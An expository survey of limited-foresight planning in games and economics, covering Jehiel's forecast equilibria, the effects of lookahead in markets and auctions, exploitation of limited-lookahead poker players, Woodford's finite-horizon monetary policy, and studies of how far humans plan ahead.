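When several agents plan, the cost of a decision depends on how the others respond, and their responses depend on how far ahead they look. A shop considering a price cut must predict whether its rival will match it, and a rival that plans a week ahead may respond differently from one that plans a year ahead. The terminal cost is also uncertain, because the cost of any state at the end of the window depends on everyone's later decisions.

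Chess programs avoid most of this difficulty by assuming that the opponent will make the most damaging reply. That assumption makes little sense if the players share some interests, as two shops do when both would profit from higher prices.

### Forecasts that are correct as far as they go

In *Limited horizon forecast in repeated alternate games*, Jehiel (1995) proposed an equilibrium for two players who take turns in a game that never ends. Before each move, player i forecasts the nᵢ moves that would follow each available action, then picks the action with the best average result over those moves. In an (n₁, n₂)-equilibrium, all the forecasts are correct, including those for actions the player does not choose.

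Suppose two shops take turns setting a high or a low price, and each price lasts two periods, until that shop's next turn. A shop's cost in each period is how much less profit it makes than it would by undercutting a high-priced rival.

| | Rival's price is high | Rival's price is low |
|---|---|---|
| Own price is high | 1 | 6 |
| Own price is low | 0 | 3 |

If the shops consider only the current period, a low price is always cheaper, so both set low prices and pay 3 per period.

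Now suppose that each shop forecasts one move of its rival, and that both always copy the other's last price. A shop facing a high price pays 1 + 1 = 2 if it keeps its own price high and 0 + 3 = 3 if it cuts its price, so it stays high. A shop facing a low price pays 3 + 3 = 6 if it stays low and 6 + 1 = 7 if it goes high, so it stays low. A shop that expects its rival to copy therefore does best by copying too, so the forecasts are correct. Shops that start with high prices keep them and pay 1 per period. Always setting low prices is also an equilibrium.

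If each shop also forecasts its own next move, copying is no longer an equilibrium. A shop facing a low price compares 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 for staying low with 6 + 1 + 1 = 8 for going high, so it goes high. Because it will not match a cut, a rival that knows this will make one. Looking one move further removes the threat that kept prices high. *Limited Foresight* (Lilico, 2003) reports Jehiel's general finding that players can sometimes do better with shorter foresight.

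Jehiel proved that if the number of actions is finite, an equilibrium of this kind always exists and the players' behaviour repeats in cycles. The set of equilibria does not depend on how much of the past the players can remember.

Players can keep making wrong forecasts about actions that nobody takes. In the example with two forecast moves, both shops could keep their prices high for years because each wrongly believes that the other would match a cut, and neither ever tests the belief. *Learning to Play Limited Forecast Equilibria* (Jehiel, 1998) studies players who learn during the game. They rank a finite set of forecasting rules, demote rules whose predictions fail, and occasionally make a mistake. Jehiel proved that as mistakes become very rare, the players eventually play a true equilibrium, in which forecasts about untried actions are also correct, almost all the time. An isolated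 mistake is enough to expose a wrong belief about untried actions, whereas it takes several mistakes close together to upset correct forecasts.

### Predicting one's own moves

A player in Jehiel's model chooses only the current action and takes its own later moves as given. This is like truncated rollout with no terminal cost and with the player's actual future behaviour as the base policy. A predictive controller, by contrast, also plans its later controls, and often changes them when it replans.

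The two can behave quite differently. *Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Learning* gives an example from Jehiel (2003) in which a single agent collects rewards and sees one step beyond the current one. Going down ends the task with a reward of 1. Going up earns nothing yet and leads to a second choice. At that second choice, going up earns 2 but leads to a loss of at least 0.5 at the last step, while going down earns nothing but allows a reward of 2 at the last step.

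An agent that has learned its own habits correctly predicts that it will go down at the second choice, because 0 + 2 is more than 2 − 0.5. But at the first choice its horizon doesn't reach the last step, so going up seems to earn nothing and it takes the 1. Even if it values the last step at the average of the two possible rewards, 2 and −1, going up looks worth only 0.5. A predictive controller without a terminal cost would plan to go up twice for a reward of 2. After the first move its horizon would include the last step, and it would change its plan and still collect 2, the best possible total and more than the first agent gets, even though its original plan was wrong.

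Lilico reports that the economist Ariel Rubinstein objected to both models. If players plan moves that they later abandon, their opponents correctly predict what they will do but they themselves do not. Jehiel's players avoid this inconsistency but treat their own future moves as facts, even though they control them. Lilico answers that Jehiel's equilibrium is formally equivalent to one in which players control all their moves within the horizon but rule out plans they would not follow.

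Players can also guess at what lies beyond the horizon. *Limited Foresight May Force Cooperation* (Jehiel, 2001) assumes that this guess varies at random with the player's state of mind. Under this assumption, cooperation is the only equilibrium in some repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Competition does not necessarily eliminate short-sighted players. Heller (2015) found that planners who look one step ahead can coexist stably with planners who look three steps ahead in a population that plays the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

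### When everyone looks further ahead

In *On the Implications of Lookahead Search in Game Playing*, Mirrokni, Thain and Vetta (2018) asked whether society gains when all players search k moves ahead instead of one. Each player builds a tree of depth k and works backwards from its end. Only k − 1 moves remain in the tree after the player's own, so the player assumes that the others look less far ahead than they do.

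Their clearest example is a market with two firms that take turns choosing how much of the same product to make. In suitable units, production costs nothing and the price is 1 minus total output. If its rival makes p, a firm that considers only the current turn makes (1−p)/2, so both settle at 1/3. A firm that looks two turns ahead expects its rival to reply in this short-sighted way. It chooses the output q that maximises

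q(1−q−p) + q(1−q)/2

which is its profit this turn plus its profit after the reply. The best choice is q = 1/2 − p/3, so two such firms settle at 3/8 each.

Each firm produces more, hoping that its rival will produce less, but neither cuts its output. Output rises by 12.5%, the price falls from 0.33 to 0.25, and each firm's profit falls by 16%. Buyers gain more than the firms lose, so total surplus rises by 5.5%. Total surplus is highest when firms look two turns ahead, since with very long lookahead it rises by 4.9%.

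The false assumption about the rival matters even more if the firms care only about the outcome after the last move they consider. A firm that looks two turns ahead then makes 1/2, and a rival that looks one turn ahead makes 1/4. The long-sighted firm earns 0.125 and the rival earns 0.063, compared with 0.111 each when both are short-sighted. But if both look two turns ahead, each makes 1/2 and waits for the other to produce less, so the price falls to zero and neither earns anything. A player can therefore gain by estimating its opponent's horizon. *Computing rational decisions in extensive games with limited foresight* (Turrini, 2015) studies players with limited foresight who form models of their opponents.

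The effect on society was different in other games, as the results of Mirrokni and colleagues show.

| Game | Looking one move ahead | Looking further ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Two firms choosing output | 89% of the best possible surplus | 94% with two moves |
| Auctions for advertising places | can be arbitrarily bad | optimal or within a constant factor of the optimum with two moves |
| Choosing routes through traffic | total delay within a constant factor of the optimum | the same, with a factor of at most 10.5 for two moves |
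| Sharing the cost of a network among n players | cost can be n times the optimum | at most n/k times the optimum with k moves |
| Sharing resources, general case | can be very poor | can be worse than the optimum by a factor that grows with √n |
| Sharing resources, each player paid what their action adds | within a constant factor of the optimum | can be arbitrarily bad with two moves |

In the auctions, the highest bidder gets the most visible advertising place and pays the next-highest bid for each click. If bidders who look two moves ahead expect the most harmful next move, every equilibrium gives the best places to the advertisers who value them most. This can fail if they expect an average next move. In a four-bidder example from Mirrokni and colleagues, the advertiser with the lowest value gets the best place, but the total value is only 2.5% below the optimum.

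Lookahead helps with the network because players can expect others to follow them. Suppose ten players share an old road that costs 10, so each pays 1, and a new road would cost 1.01. A player who looks one move ahead doesn't switch, because using the new road alone costs more than 1. A player who looks two moves ahead switches, expecting someone to follow so that each pays about 0.51. Someone does follow, because staying on the old road now costs 1.11.

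The last row of the table comes from a game in which two players each choose one of three actions, B, T or G. If both choose G, the total value is κ, which can be arbitrarily large, and if both choose B, it is 12. A player who looks two moves ahead expects to get 6 from choosing B, because the other would answer with T. The player expects only 4 from T and 5 from G, because the other would answer with G in both cases. Both players therefore choose B, and neither answers with T as the other expected. Players who look only one move ahead end up choosing G and get a total of κ.

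### Opponents with hidden cards

Lookahead is harder in games such as poker because players can't see each other's cards. Brown, Sandholm and Amos point out in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* that states in such games have no well-defined values, so the lookahead methods used for chess don't apply.

Suppose one player in rock-paper-scissors secretly picks first and the other then picks without knowing the choice. The best strategy for both is to play each option a third of the time, and rock, paper and scissors then all have an expected result of zero. A first player who looks one move ahead and uses these exact values has no reason to prefer any option, so they might always pick rock. The opponent will soon notice and always pick paper.

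*Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kroer and Sandholm, 2019) studies how a fully rational player can exploit an opponent who looks only k moves ahead. The opponent assigns a fixed value to every position and chooses the action with the highest expected value k moves later. It takes the rational player's strategy into account within those k moves but not afterwards. For example, suppose the opponent looks one move ahead and values the position after a bluff by assuming that the rational player folds half the time. It will keep bluffing even if the rational player never folds.

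A program can find the best way to exploit the limited player in polynomial time if that player always knows the exact position, looks one move ahead, and breaks ties by a fixed rule or to the rational player's disadvantage. The problem is NP-hard if the limited player doesn't always know the exact position, looks at least two moves ahead, or breaks ties in the rational player's favour. In the last case, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than 7/8 of the best result unless P = NP.

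Kroer and Sandholm tested their algorithm on Kuhn poker, which has three cards and 55 positions, and on a game with two kings, two jacks and 199 positions. The algorithm solved every case of Kuhn poker in under 0.2 seconds and most cases of the larger game in under 2 seconds. It couldn't solve a third game, with 1,935 positions, within two hours.

Kroer and Sandholm gave the limited player the exact values from an equilibrium, then added random errors of different sizes and averaged at least 1,000 runs for each setting. In Kuhn poker with exact values, the rational player could still exploit a limited player who looked one move ahead, but a limited player who looked two moves ahead did as well as in equilibrium. The rational player's winnings rose steadily as the errors grew. In the larger game, looking one move ahead was much worse than looking two moves ahead when the errors were small,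 but about as good when they were large. In the 2015 version of the paper, they also reported a lookahead pathology.

These experiments assume that the rational player knows the opponent's values. Kroer and Sandholm warn that a player who is wrong about those values may lose by trying to exploit the opponent.

Brown and colleagues repair the lookahead itself by letting the opponent choose, at the edge of the window, among several strategies for the rest of the game. The searching player prepares for all of them. In rock-paper-scissors, "always rock" then looks bad because the opponent can choose "always paper", and only an equal mixture of the three moves is safe. Parallel rollout also compares several continuations, but there the decision-maker chooses the best one, while here the opponent chooses the most damaging one. Using this method on a four-core processor, their program beat two earlier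 top programs at no-limit Texas hold'em.

### Households and firms that plan a few periods ahead

Most macroeconomic models assume rational expectations, which means that households and firms plan for the whole future and that their forecasts agree with the model. *Monetary Policy Analysis When Planning Horizons Are Finite* (Woodford, 2018) replaced this with planning over a limited number of periods, in a model based on programs for chess and go. Households use lookahead with a learned terminal cost, working out their best plan up to the horizon and judging their situation at that point by a value function learned from experience.

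The learned values work well when conditions resemble the past, and the predictions can then be close to those under rational expectations. But the values can't reflect the effects of a policy or shock that people have hardly ever experienced. This matters most when the unusual situation lasts beyond people's planning horizon, as it may when a central bank has cut its interest rate to zero and can't cut it further.

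Suppose the central bank promises to lower its interest rate for a single quarter two years from now. In a simple model with rational expectations and fixed prices, the promise raises spending today by as much as an immediate cut of the same size. A household that plans one year ahead ignores the promise. If 80% of households plan at least one quarter ahead, 80% of those plan at least two, and so on, the promise has 0.8^8, or 17%, of the effect of an immediate cut. If the promised cut is five years away, it has about 1% of the effect.

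Finite planning also weakens the neo-Fisherian argument that a central bank can bring inflation down by committing itself to a low interest rate for a long time, because in the long run a low rate is compatible only with low inflation. Woodford shows that this prediction depends on using rational expectations in circumstances where they are unreliable. People with short horizons respond to cheap credit now instead of working backwards from a distant future in which inflation is low.

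Later estimates of a model of this kind imply that most households and firms plan less than two years ahead, which makes announcements about future policy considerably less powerful. The model also explains why the economy responds slowly to shocks, without the assumptions economists usually add, such as habits in consumption and prices tied to past inflation. However, the evidence is indirect because it comes from the behaviour of the whole economy, and people who doubt that the central bank will keep its promises would also respond weakly to announcements.

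Central banks can have short horizons too. Lilico models a bank that sets interest rates in an economy where changes in employment persist. Such a bank is tempted to raise employment by creating more inflation than people expect, and because people anticipate this, inflation ends up higher than it needs to be. Lilico finds that this inflation bias grows as the bank looks further ahead. This is probably because a far-sighted bank counts more of the lasting gain in employment and so is more tempted. Lilico compares the model to the Bank of England, which justified its decisions with a two-year forecast.

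### How far people look ahead

Researchers can't observe a person's planning horizon directly, so they infer it from the person's choices. *Expertise Increases Planning Depth in Human Gameplay* (van Opheusden et al., 2023) used a two-player game where the goal is to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. The game is simple enough to model in detail but leaves room for long plans.

Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted a search model to the players' moves. The model extends the most promising lines first, scores positions by patterns such as three pieces in a row, and sometimes overlooks a pattern. In one experiment, 30 people played over five sessions. The estimated planning depth increased with expertise, both in the laboratory and in a much larger set of games from a mobile app. The researchers also checked the model against response times and eye movements, which makes it more credible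 that the fitted depth reflects real planning.

Expertise can also improve play in other ways. Mirrokni and colleagues describe the psychologist Adriaan de Groot's finding that chess players of every standard used essentially the same kind of lookahead. Stronger players were better at evaluating positions, which in control terms means they had a better terminal cost, and at deciding which lines to extend.

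People may also seem short-sighted because they simplify the problem. Someone who leaves irrelevant obstacles out of their plan, as people did in the maze study by Ho and colleagues, may overlook one ten steps away even if they have planned much further ahead. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by varying an obstacle's distance and its relevance to the route. A short horizon would make people miss distant obstacles even when they are important, whereas simplification would make them miss unimportant ones even when they are close.

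A reanalysis of 12 experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma concluded that participants had limited foresight and assigned values to the situations their short plans could lead to. These values were related to the payoffs in a way that fits a dislike of unequal outcomes. If this is right, people can cooperate for a long time without planning far ahead, because they value mutual cooperation for itself.

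A change in horizon can also look like a change in taste. Lilico and Jehiel modelled people who smoke when young and quit when older, and showed that a change in horizon can produce this pattern without addiction, new health information or any change in how much the person enjoys smoking. This is a possible explanation, not evidence that people quit for this reason.

When someone fails to get something, it can be hard to tell whether they didn't want it or planned badly. Suppose a person uses their only key on a nearby door and then can't open the one in front of a blue gem. An observer who assumes perfect planning would conclude that the person didn't want the gem. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that allows for bad plans. It models people as searching up to a limited, variable number of states,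 carrying out the partial plan they have found, and then planning again. The program inferred goals more accurately than a standard method that doesn't model the limits of planning, and often needed far less computation.
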